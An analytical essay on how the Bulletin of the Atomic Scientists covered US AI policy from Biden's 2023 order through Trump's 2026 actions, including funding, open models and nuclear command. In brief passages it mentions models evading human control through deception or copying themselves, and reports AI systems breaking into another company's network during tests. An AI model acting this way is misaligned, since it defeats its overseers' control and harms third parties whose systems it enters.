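# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on US AI policy, from Biden's 2023 executive order to the Trump administration

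## The Bulletin and US AI policy, 2023 to 2026

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a Chicago nonprofit that publishes a magazine and a free website about man-made dangers: nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence (AI). It also sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock whose distance from midnight represents how close the world is to catastrophe.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the companies building the most powerful AI systems to report on their safety testing. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and his administration set out to speed up AI development. The Bulletin published assessments of these changes by a board of scientists, its own staff and outside authors who disagree with one another.

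Only some of that writing concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of nuclear war or a severe pandemic. AI might cause such harm through misuse (someone designs a pathogen with a model's help), failure (a military system gives a false warning) or loss of control (people can no longer correct a system or switch it off). The Bulletin also covers AI policy issues outside this category at length, including biased chatbots, lost jobs and polluting data centers.

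### The magazine and its Clock

Scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started the Bulletin in December 1945 as a mimeographed newsletter, with Eugene Rabinowitch as founding editor. The January 2026 Clock statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), also lists Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer as founders. *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025) places the two more loosely among its early leaders, supporters and contributors. John Mecklin became editor in chief in 2014 and held the post through most of the coverage discussed here. Sharon Weinberger has since succeeded him.

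The Clock dates from 1947 and was chiefly a nuclear symbol for its first sixty years. Kennette Benedict, who became executive director in 2005, had it redesigned and in January 2007 widened it to include climate change and other technologies. Some board members and the Chicago Tribune objected that this would dilute the message. Benedict told Mecklin that she was going back to the founders, who had written about all sorts of technologies in the early issues. Rabinowitch had expected the bomb to be the first of many dangers from modern science.

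In 2008 Benedict split the Bulletin's board in two. A governing board took charge of money and communications. A Science and Security Board of experts on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies advises on editorial content and sets the Doomsday Clock. It announces the setting each January after consulting a third body, the Board of Sponsors, whose members include eight Nobel laureates. The Clock stood at 90 seconds to midnight in January 2023 and January 2024, at 89 in 2025 and at 85 in 2026, the closest ever. It stood at 17 minutes at the end of the Cold War, according to The Journal's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight*.

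These numbers represent a group's judgment, not a measured probability. The Bulletin calls the Clock an educational tool. Because one hand stands for every threat at once, a move of four seconds cannot show how much AI had to do with it. For that, a reader needs the board's written explanation, which covers AI along with many other subjects. The chapter on technology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), begins with AI and then covers disinformation, cuts to research budgets, military rivalry in space and missile defense.

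The Bulletin's AI coverage grew out of its biosecurity coverage. When Mecklin joined in 2011, the magazine's three areas of coverage were nuclear, climate and biosecurity. Biosecurity gradually became "disruptive technologies," and Mecklin saw the new name as an opportunity to cover AI. Evening talks at an AI research institute in about 2006 had convinced him that the field would matter. The first AI articles dealt mostly with ethics. They made the Bulletin a natural place for writers who feared superintelligence, a system far more capable than people that might dominate or kill them.

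The heading has stayed broad. In *Introduction* (Goudarzi, 2025), disruptive technologies editor Sara Goudarzi treats misinformation and AI as two connected forces. This breadth is one reason an article filed under a heading that suggests catastrophe may be about fake images or school essays.

### Who writes for the Bulletin

The Bulletin publishes the annual Clock statement under the signature of its Science and Security Board, which is responsible for setting the Clock. The statement is the closest thing in the Bulletin to an institutional position on AI. But board members from several fields write it jointly (the chair, Daniel Holz, is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago), and it has little room for the details of AI regulation. The main 2026 text gives one sentence to the revocation of Biden's order. It conveys what the board thinks of the direction of US policy, but includes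 almost nothing about which rules the board would write instead.

Staff reporting carries less institutional weight. The Bulletin employs editors and reporters, takes on interns, and appoints editorial fellows to write on an assigned subject. *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026) advertised places in biosecurity and in disruptive technology and AI, and said the editor in chief would choose the fellows in consultation with the chief executive and editorial staff. An editor who appoints a fellow or commissions a story vouches for the quality of the work, but the Science and Security Board does not sign it.

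Frances Mack, an editorial intern and freelance journalist, wrote the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' news article on Trump's AI Action Plan, *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025). Much of the article's analysis comes from Mason Kortz and Alejandra Caraballo, two clinical instructors at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic. Mack reported Caraballo's forecast that an American lead in AI might last only a year or two, but neither the magazine nor its board adopted it.

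Outside contributors write the rest. The Bulletin invites opinion pieces of 800 to 1,300 words and analyses of up to 3,000 words for its website, and longer features for its magazine. It asks its magazine authors for strong arguments. It therefore publishes people who argue for a position, and their positions conflict. Goudarzi's introduction to the AI articles in the 80th anniversary issue describes both people who expect human-level AI soon and people who think such talk distracts from present harms. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who sees "nowhere near a consensus view on what the next decade of AI holds."

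The organization as a whole professes only very general positions. On its About page, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists promises to be nonpartisan and admits to one prejudice, against extinction. People who want a licensing agency for AI and people who think one would do harm could both agree with that. The Bulletin also says there that it is no debating society and wants to fix problems, which may be why The Journal's news report calls it an "advocacy group", though the Bulletin calls itself a media organization. Both labels are partly accurate, since the board tells governments what to do every January and the newsroom reports on what they did.

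### Money from the Future of Life Institute

One funder of the Bulletin's AI coverage, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI), has a direct interest in the policies under discussion because it campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. In March 2025, while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, FLI submitted its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), which asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and a compulsory off-switch on all advanced AI. Later that year, it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. FLI's *Open letters* page lists more than 134,000 signatures for that call.

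The institute's grant to the magazine became public in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), an entry in its list of grants, gives the amount as $315,975 and the purpose as articles on how AI developers gain influence and power in politics, information control and military systems. On October 6, 2025, the Bulletin's newsletter announced a year-long series on that subject, *The AI Power Trip* (2025), and named the institute as its supporter. Mack's article on the Action Plan, published more than two months earlier, also ends with a line crediting the institute. The institute had lobbied the White House over the plan in March, and by the end of July it was paying toward journalism about the plan.

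The institute's grant is large for a small magazine, though it does not dominate the budget. The Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report* puts revenue for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025 at $3.5 million, with 19 percent from foundation grants. The institute's grant equals about 9 percent of that year's revenue and nearly half of the foundation money. The magazine has had larger donors, including the MacArthur Foundation, whose *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* page records a 2021 grant of $1.5 million for a little over three years, or roughly $460,000 a year.

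Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, which the Science and Security Board consults before it sets the Clock. The institute was also among the advocacy groups that helped publicize the 2026 Clock statement.

The Bulletin, however, publishes an editorial independence policy on its website and has publicly promised to be fair-minded, a promise that includes the belief that government policy must rest on facts and not on ideology. Readers can judge whether the magazine has kept these commitments only from its articles, and Mack's is a useful test because the funder's wishes for the Action Plan are on record. The article covers political bias in chatbots, the job market, power plants and the race with China. It does not mention a moratorium or an off-switch, or discuss loss of control, which is the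 institute's first concern. These omissions count against the idea that the funder dictated the content.

Less direct influence is harder to rule out. The grant paid for scrutiny of AI companies, so the Bulletin had money for that subject that it might not have had for an inquiry into the costs of regulation. Mack quotes two outside experts, both largely critical of the plan, and no independent defender of it, though a young reporter on a short deadline could have produced the same balance without a grant. The credit line is still a good reason to look for arguments the article leaves out, but not to dismiss what it reports.

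### Federal AI policy, October 2023 to June 2026

Nearly all the events below are acts of the executive branch. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. The next president can revoke it without asking Congress, so a policy could be reversed in a week.

- October 30, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Among much else, it obliged the developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model do harm, run to find its dangers.
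- November 1, 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, a body for testing models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order, keeping what Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, describes as a campaign promise.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signed a replacement order that made American dominance in AI the goal and gave agencies 180 days to review what they had done under Biden's order. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* points out, it left the future of the AI Safety Institute open.
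- June 3, 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The word "safety" went from the title.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House had passed in May. The ban would have been a case of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.
- July 23, 2025: The White House released its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 federal actions. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes support for open-source AI alongside work on model evaluations and biosecurity. That support extends to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
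- December 11, 2025: Trump signed an order against state AI laws, returning by executive action to a fight that the administration's allies had lost in the Senate.
- March 20, 2026: The White House published its recommendations to Congress for AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute put out a response two days later.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed an order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

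## The case for binding safety rules: Biden's order and its revocation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded to Biden's order on October 30, 2023, when he could read only a White House fact sheet about it. In the subtitle of *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, he called it "A great start that perhaps doesn't go far enough." The article appeared in his own newsletter, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) led its November 2 newsletter with it. Other experts said much the same that week in Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say*.

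Marcus liked the order's breadth, from bioweapons and cybersecurity to privacy, bias, education and workers' rights. He complained that Britain's AI summit that same week had narrowed its focus to long-term risk. Only part of his article is about catastrophic risk, but most of his objections concern one passage of the fact sheet, on safety testing, which bears directly on that risk.

### What companies had to report

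The final text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, mostly with instructions to federal agencies. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarizes the order's provisions on visas for AI researchers, patent guidance, help for small businesses and a labor market report, as well as its long section on safety and security.

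That section contained the order's main demand on AI developers. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose a reporting duty on companies developing "dual-use foundation models." The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, with many uses. It counted as dual-use if it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave two examples of misuse: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks. Its third example was a loss-of-control risk, that a model could evade human control through deception.

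Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held a model's trained parameters, and how those parameters were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and any steps taken to reduce the dangers found.

The order left the Commerce Secretary to decide which models the duty covered, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, developers had to report any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running constantly at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations.

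Marcus had asked whether GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would count. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. On that estimate, the interim rule would not have covered GPT-4; it was aimed at the next generation of models.

### Marcus's objections and the final text

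Marcus wanted to know who would decide what counts as a serious risk, and he expected companies to argue that their own products fell below the line. The order's final text largely deals with this. The Commerce Secretary would set the conditions for reporting, and until then the threshold was based on the amount of computing used in training, which a company could hardly dispute. But the amount of computing reflects the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model. A developer who found a way to train an equally dangerous model with computing below the threshold would have had nothing to report until the Secretary changed the conditions.

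He also objected that companies would share only their own tests, and the order's text supports him. Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on testing, a company had to hand over the results of any red-team tests "that the company has conducted" on certain subjects, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to send. NIST's guidance might have made the tests more uniform, but the companies would still have run them. The order told the Energy Department to build its own tools for assessing nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, but it did not require developers to submit their models for assessment with those tools. The reporting section also did not provide for publishing the results, so outside scientists who suspected an untested danger had no way to check.

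Marcus's most serious complaint was that a company could tell the government about a risk and release the model anyway. The reporting section gave officials no power to delay or forbid a release. If a company's tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company would have fully met its duty under that section by reporting the result.

Marcus wanted something closer to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, an idea he had already put to the Senate. A drug company must submit evidence before it can sell a new drug, and the agency approves the drug only if the benefits outweigh the risks. For AI, Marcus proposed review by independent scientists. A developer would have to show that its model was safe enough, whereas Biden's order only required it to disclose what it knew. The article does not address a difficulty with this comparison.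 A trial can measure whether a drug works for its stated use, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and reviewers would have to weigh all of them against a small chance of a very large harm. That is a reason to limit the review to a few grave dangers, such as the three in the order's definition, but it does not justify a system in which nobody can block a model.

Soon after the article appeared, Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies self-driving cars, pointed out to Marcus what he called a loophole big enough for an aircraft carrier. The duty covered only foundation models. Many AI systems, including those in most driverless cars at the time, did not rely on such models, and a company might add a few components to its product and deny that it was a foundation model. Cummings was right about the cars, but the loophole was much smaller for catastrophic risk. The interim threshold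 applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, so relabeling would have achieved little, and the lower threshold for biological data covered specialized models that might help someone design a pathogen.

### The Clock statement of January 2024

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board discussed the order three months later in *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the statement that kept the Clock at 90 seconds. The board first addressed the order in its discussion of biological threats. It feared that chatbots would help people without expertise obtain and use dangerous organisms, and it noted that the order called for better screening of synthetic DNA purchases. "Though a useful step, the order is not legally binding," it wrote. It later listed the order with European and United Nations initiatives as "only tiny steps."

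The remark about legal force is only partly right. As Dougall and Ostrowski explain, the order promoted DNA screening through federal money, by having agencies that fund life science research make sure their grantees bought from suppliers who screen. A privately funded laboratory could buy elsewhere. But the order also told the Commerce Secretary to *require* reports from companies, under an existing law. It would have been more accurate for the board to write that the order bound companies to very little and that the next president could cancel it. Lloyd Whitman, a former White House science official, had made the second point in the Atlantic Council's *What does Biden's new executive order mean for the future of AI?*, where he called for bipartisan legislation.

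The board was also cautious about how much danger AI itself posed. In its longer chapter on technology, the Bulletin described existential risk from AI as "highly contested" and argued that AI can do physical harm only through a link to something in the physical world. If someone connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, the threat to humanity would come from the nuclear weapons. This view focuses on what people connect AI to, whereas the reporting duty focused on what a model can do. The two are compatible, but someone who accepted only the board's view would have limited reason to care about red-team results.

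### The administration's reasons

Three days after Trump revoked the order, the White House explained why in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet on the replacement order. It called Biden's order "dangerous," the word the Bulletin's board would later apply to the revocation. It argued that Biden had placed burdensome and unnecessary requirements on companies, which would stifle private innovation and make the country lose a technological lead on which its economy and security depend. The administration also wanted AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas," presumably a reference to the civil rights provisions in Biden's order.

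The charge of "government control over the development of AI" exaggerates what the reporting duty did. The duty forbade nothing, and its threshold was high enough that it applied only to the largest developers. The fact sheet gives no estimate of the cost and no example of a product that the order had delayed. The complaint is stronger against other parts of the order, such as the checks that cloud computing companies would have had to make on foreign customers. Some Republicans in Congress also objected that the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting information on AI models, though a person could agree with them and still want the reports.

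The security argument deserves more weight than the fact sheet's language suggests. If foreign rivals would build equally powerful systems with less care, slowing American companies could leave the world no safer. This argument works against a licensing system or a pause, but it is much weaker against requiring companies to give the government test results they already have. The replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ordered a review in which officials had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. It included no separate test for whether a measure reduced a danger.

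### What lapsed and what continued

The practical effect was smaller than either side's language implied, because much of the order had never come into force. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors federal testing of AI models, went through the programs one by one that month in ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*

| Work connected with Biden's order | Position in late January 2025 |
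|---|---|
| Reports on frontier models and large computing clusters | Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 but never made it final. Trump's freeze on new regulations halted it. |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers training large models | Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but never made it final. The freeze halted it too. |
| Guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI | The guidance stood, but the White House budget office had 60 days to revise it. |
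| Finished documents, such as NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI | ARI expected them to survive. |
| A pilot program giving researchers computing power and data | ARI expected existing projects to go on, with new ones in doubt. |
| The AI Safety Institute | It continued, because it rested on older Commerce Department powers. |

The reporting duty was thus one of the least secure parts of the order, though it mattered most for catastrophic risk. Biden's officials took almost eleven months to propose a permanent rule and ran out of time to finalize it. The revocation then removed the instruction on which the rule was based. Sixteen leading AI companies had separately and voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would arrange independent security tests and share information, but ARI could not tell whether the companies would keep those promises.

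### Paris, February 2025

The next public test of the new policy was the AI Action Summit in France. On February 6, 2025, as France opened a week of events around the summit, the Bulletin published *Will the Paris artificial intelligence summit set a unified approach* (2025) by Mia Hoffmann, Mina Narayanan and Owen J. Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the title, they asked whether the meeting would produce a common approach to governing AI or be "just another conference."

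Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in France that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry," as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Their refusal is weaker evidence of indifference to safety than it may seem, because the Future of Life Institute, which wants far stricter rules than Biden's, had also urged countries not to sign. The institute thought the text too vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Washington was not alone in turning away from safety rules. The CSIS account also describes leaders who preferred to talk about speeding up AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity."

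### How much the revocation moved the Clock

The board set the Clock at 89 seconds on January 28, 2025, eight days after the revocation. The main statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), does not mention the revocation, perhaps only because it reviews the events of 2024. Its concerns about AI were disinformation, the design of biological weapons, and the use of AI in military targeting, which might extend to nuclear decisions. Herb Lin, the board member who spoke about technology that day, discussed only weapons and disinformation in the remarks quoted in Dombovari's *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025).

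A year later the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds and this time mentioned the revocation, which it said reflected "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety." Steve Fetter, the board member who spoke on technology in 2026, criticized both the revocation and the administration's action against state AI laws, in a press release reposted by CNDP, an Indian anti-nuclear coalition.

US regulation of AI companies was probably a minor reason for moving the Doomsday Clock. The main text of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement gives two paragraphs each to nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats, but only one paragraph of four sentences to AI, including the revocation. Two of the statement's four recommendations deal with AI, asking governments to reduce the prospect of AI-made biological threats and to agree on guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear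 command. None asks for the return of Biden's order or for any reporting law, although the board does ask Congress to reverse Trump's policy on renewable energy. The military and biological uses of AI mattered more to the decision, and they were among the concerns that The Irish Times' *Doomsday Clock moves closer than ever to midnight* (2026) reported from the announcement.

The board also does not explain how revoking the order makes any particular disaster more likely. In its longer chapter on technology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mentions the revocation right after warning that heavy reliance on AI systems that nobody can inspect "could present a serious danger" in nuclear command and control. A reader might take the revocation as a cause of that danger. But the reporting duty applied to companies developing models, not to the armed forces' use of them, and the order excluded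 national security systems from NIST's guidelines on red-team testing. Biden's officials dealt with military AI in a separate memorandum, which, according to ARI, was still in place after the revocation. In the same chapter, the Bulletin says that other major powers also put innovation ahead of safety, but it does not call their approach "dangerous."

The board could have made a better argument. Developers usually learn what a new model can do before anyone else. If they must tell the government, officials have some time to press the company to add safeguards, warn the suppliers of synthetic DNA, or ask Congress for emergency powers. Without that requirement, officials may find out about a dangerous ability only when someone uses it. On this account, the revocation increased the risk of misuse by removing a compulsory early warning. The increase was probably modest, because the permanent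 rule was unfinished, the companies chose their own tests, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release after an alarming report. The revocation mostly removed something later law could have built on. The word "dangerous" is defensible for a policy that makes dominance the only standard, but the board doesn't explain how the policy creates danger.

### A voluntary version in 2026

Less than five months after the board's criticism, the administration returned to examining models before release. Under Trump's order of June 2, 2026, companies can give the government access to their most capable models for thirty days before public release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026). A draft in May had allowed ninety days. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations explained that the president held back that draft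 over concerns that the delay would hurt American laboratories in competition with China.

The plan goes further than Biden's in two respects. Officials get access to the model itself, whereas Biden's order gave them only the company's account of its tests. The threshold also depends on what a model can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a classified set of tests of a model's abilities in cyberattack and defense. The administration's own order therefore undercuts the claim that government scrutiny before release is needless. But the framework is voluntary under the White House order, so a developer can decline.

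Marcus reacted much as he first had in 2023. In *The White House's shambolic AI policy* (2026), he called the new order "genuinely a step in the right direction" but objected that companies could ignore the testing and that it dealt mainly with cybersecurity. The second limit matters a good deal for catastrophic risk, because a model that was unremarkable at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen might never meet the order's definition, though it would clearly have met Biden's.

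## The case for lighter or narrower rules, and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, as Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, the Bulletin ran a series of open memos to the new president. Gronlund (2025), in a memo dated January 17, asked him to stop leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to a single person. McKenzie (2025) offered reasons to act on climate. Four more memos dealt with AI and autonomous weapons. The earliest was out by January 18, two days before the inauguration, and all four preceded the February 6 article on the Paris summit. None of their titles calls for compulsory safety tests or the kind of pre-release review Marcus wanted.

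### Cetin on open models

Ozan Ahmet Cetin works at the Washington office of SETA, a Turkish think tank. In *Memo to Trump*, Cetin (2025) asked Trump to keep one Biden policy, a friendly attitude to open-source AI. He used the term for models and trained parameters that anyone may use and modify for free, including open-weight models. A small company can adapt such a model without paying for the training.

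Cetin acknowledged two fears about open models, malicious use and access by competitors such as China, but called both exaggerated. On misuse, he argued that a community of experts constantly examines open models, finds their weaknesses and offers fixes, which arguably "helps prune pathways to potential existential risks." On China, he argued that AI changes too fast for anyone to protect a lead by secrecy. He thought the contest that matters is over whose standards, infrastructure and ethical frameworks the rest of the world adopts, and that a country that restricts its models may lose it.

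The argument about misuse comes from ordinary software, including Linux, which Cetin cites, and it applies poorly to AI models. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, users install the patch because they want to be safe. A person who wants a model's help with a pathogen has no reason to install a safer version, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the parameters can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Outside scrutiny protects honest users but does little about the few dishonest ones, who are the source of catastrophic misuse. Cetin also suggested "secure licensing models," but a license would not stop someone willing to violate it.

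His argument about China is stronger, though he supported it with a quotation from Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, was giving away its models at the time. Zuckerberg argued that releasing any one model does not give rivals a great advantage, which may be true but has no bearing on weapons.

The dispute continued in 2026. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, written after Trump's order on frontier models, warned that further controls might restrict or even ban open models, whether or not officials intended this.

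### Scheirer on real and speculative concerns

Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, asked Trump in the title of his memo for "sensible AI policies that focus on real—not speculative—concerns." This is an appealing test for lawmakers, because regulation costs money and rules written for hypothetical systems may not address the ones people use.

Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, made a similar distinction twenty months later. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that politicians and the press were transfixed by rogue AI, although hardly anyone could explain how a language model would end humanity. Meanwhile, CNN had reported that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model that spring to produce an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts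 for a nuclear weapons program, and the military quickly prepared to intercept it by force.

The "almost" in Biddle's headline overstates how close the incident came to nuclear war, since many steps separate an intercepted ship from one. But the incident matters for Scheirer's test because it shows that a real concern can also be a very large one. Even a government that ignored every speculative danger would need rules for intelligence reports written with AI.

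The difficulty is that speculative risks can become real. In January 2025, many people would have called it speculative to worry about an AI system breaking into another company's network during a test. By September 2026, Biddle reports, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such incidents. Biddle sees no evidence of bad intentions and compares the incidents to a guided missile veering off course, but such a missile is still out of control.

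Waiting for the first real case before acting is also too late when the harm could be on the scale of a pandemic. Some dangers have no victims yet but have a mechanism that people can test, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Biden's order required developers to report the results of red-team tests. These tests are one of the few ways to find out which speculative concerns are real, so Scheirer's distinction supports testing more than it counts against it.

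### Falcone on nuclear command, compared with Slovic and Lin

Johnathan Falcone, a US Navy officer, asked for specific AI guidelines for nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications and people through which a president would learn of an attack and order a response. His is the only one of the four memos with a title that calls for new rules on a catastrophic danger.

Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had already agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch, as Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. That principle covers the last step but does not address whether a model may sort satellite images, summarize warnings or draw up the president's options.

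A blanket ban would not fill the gap either. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire calls the slogan "no AI" in nuclear command "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be of great benefit throughout the system. He notes that in 2021 a national commission on AI recommended a much narrower restriction, on using AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. If McGuire is right, useful guidelines have to address each function of the system separately. According to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organization could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on the matter.

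The best challenge to this approach is *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin on October 2, 2026, by Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin of the Science and Security Board. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI could bring about a nuclear war even while people nominally remain in charge. It would be enough for AI to shape what leaders see, faster than they can digest it, when their judgment is already poor, even if it never launched a weapon or recommended a strike.

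One weakness they describe in human judgment is psychic numbing, the failure of feeling to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Among participants who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those who read that it would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent preferred it, a drop of four percentage points.

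The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent. Most of that support was for the smaller strike, whose 100,000 deaths looked moderate compared with 2 million.

The participants saw only explicit casualty figures, and no AI took part. Slovic and Lin rightly conclude from these results that making AI more accurate cannot by itself ensure that leaders give the suffering its proper weight. Their larger claim, that AI will make matters worse, is an inference from the speed and volume of AI output, which the experiment did not test. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey rather than a president with advisers, though it is not obvious that a president would do better.

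AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is compatible with much of this, although it sounds like a rebuttal. Slovic and Lin also expect people to make the fatal decision, but they don't find that reassuring.

Falcone's proposal would regulate the technology, while Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails around the leader. Guidelines that only guaranteed a human makes the final decision would not address the danger Slovic and Lin describe, because it arises when a human does decide. But the two approaches can work together. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin set out five principles for AI in the nuclear enterprise, including meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. Falcone's guidelines could also cover how an AI system presents options to a president. Such rules could go wrong, since the side-by-side comparison in the experiment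 looks like good practice but increased support for a nuclear strike. Gronlund's memo proposes that a few other officials have a say before any nuclear use, a safeguard that does not depend on presenting the options well.

### Panter on autonomous weapons

Jonathan Panter, a political scientist and former Navy officer, wanted Trump to strengthen deterrence by giving weapons systems more autonomy. He argued that too much human control can be dangerous, because an enemy may attack if it thinks it can paralyze American forces.

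The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, for example, argues that the United States needs cheap, expendable weapons that can finish a mission alone. In a war over Taiwan, jamming could make communication with drones impossible, and a drone that needs an operator's permission to fire would then be useless. An opponent who knows that jamming will not stop these weapons has less reason to start the war. Adopting them may also be a smaller change than it sounds. Semafor describes autonomy as a continuum, in which a person flies some drones until a target is identified, and the drones then switch to autonomous mode to escape jamming.

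The same jamming creates the main problem, because if the operator cannot reach the weapon to give permission, nobody can reach it to call off the attack. Two governments trying to end a clash at sea might be unable to stop some of their weapons. Between nuclear powers, that could lead to catastrophe, and a force that usually deters war might make a rare accident much worse. Ten years earlier, the Bulletin had published an opponent of such weapons. Gubrud (2015) noted that the Obama administration had instructed the Pentagon in 2012 to develop and use autonomous weapons, and suggested that their arrival should spur efforts to stop them.

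The administration has since sought both speed and control. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) describes a memorandum of June 5, 2026, in which Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI follows the chain of command. Such an order addresses Falcone's concern in principle but does not solve the problem of a weapon that nobody can contact.

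The four memo writers therefore disagreed about more than the amount of regulation. Cetin feared that the United States would lose its influence over how the world builds AI, while Panter feared it would fail to deter an enemy. Falcone thought detailed rules were justified for a danger that had never caused a disaster, which someone who took Scheirer's title strictly might reject as speculation. Although Falcone wrote about nuclear weapons and Panter about weapons in general, a fight between autonomous conventional forces could start the kind of crisis in which a president turns to the nuclear command system.

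### The Action Plan and Mack's report

Six months later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which has three pillars. The first, on innovation, aims to remove regulations, spread AI through government and industry, and withhold some federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. The second, on infrastructure, covers chip factories, data centers and the electricity to run them. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers exports of American AI, controls on chips and rivalry with China.

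Mack reported on the AI Action Plan for the Bulletin the following week, under a headline saying that it "aims to gut regulation." But she also noted that the United States had little red tape to remove compared with Europe and, in some respects, even China.

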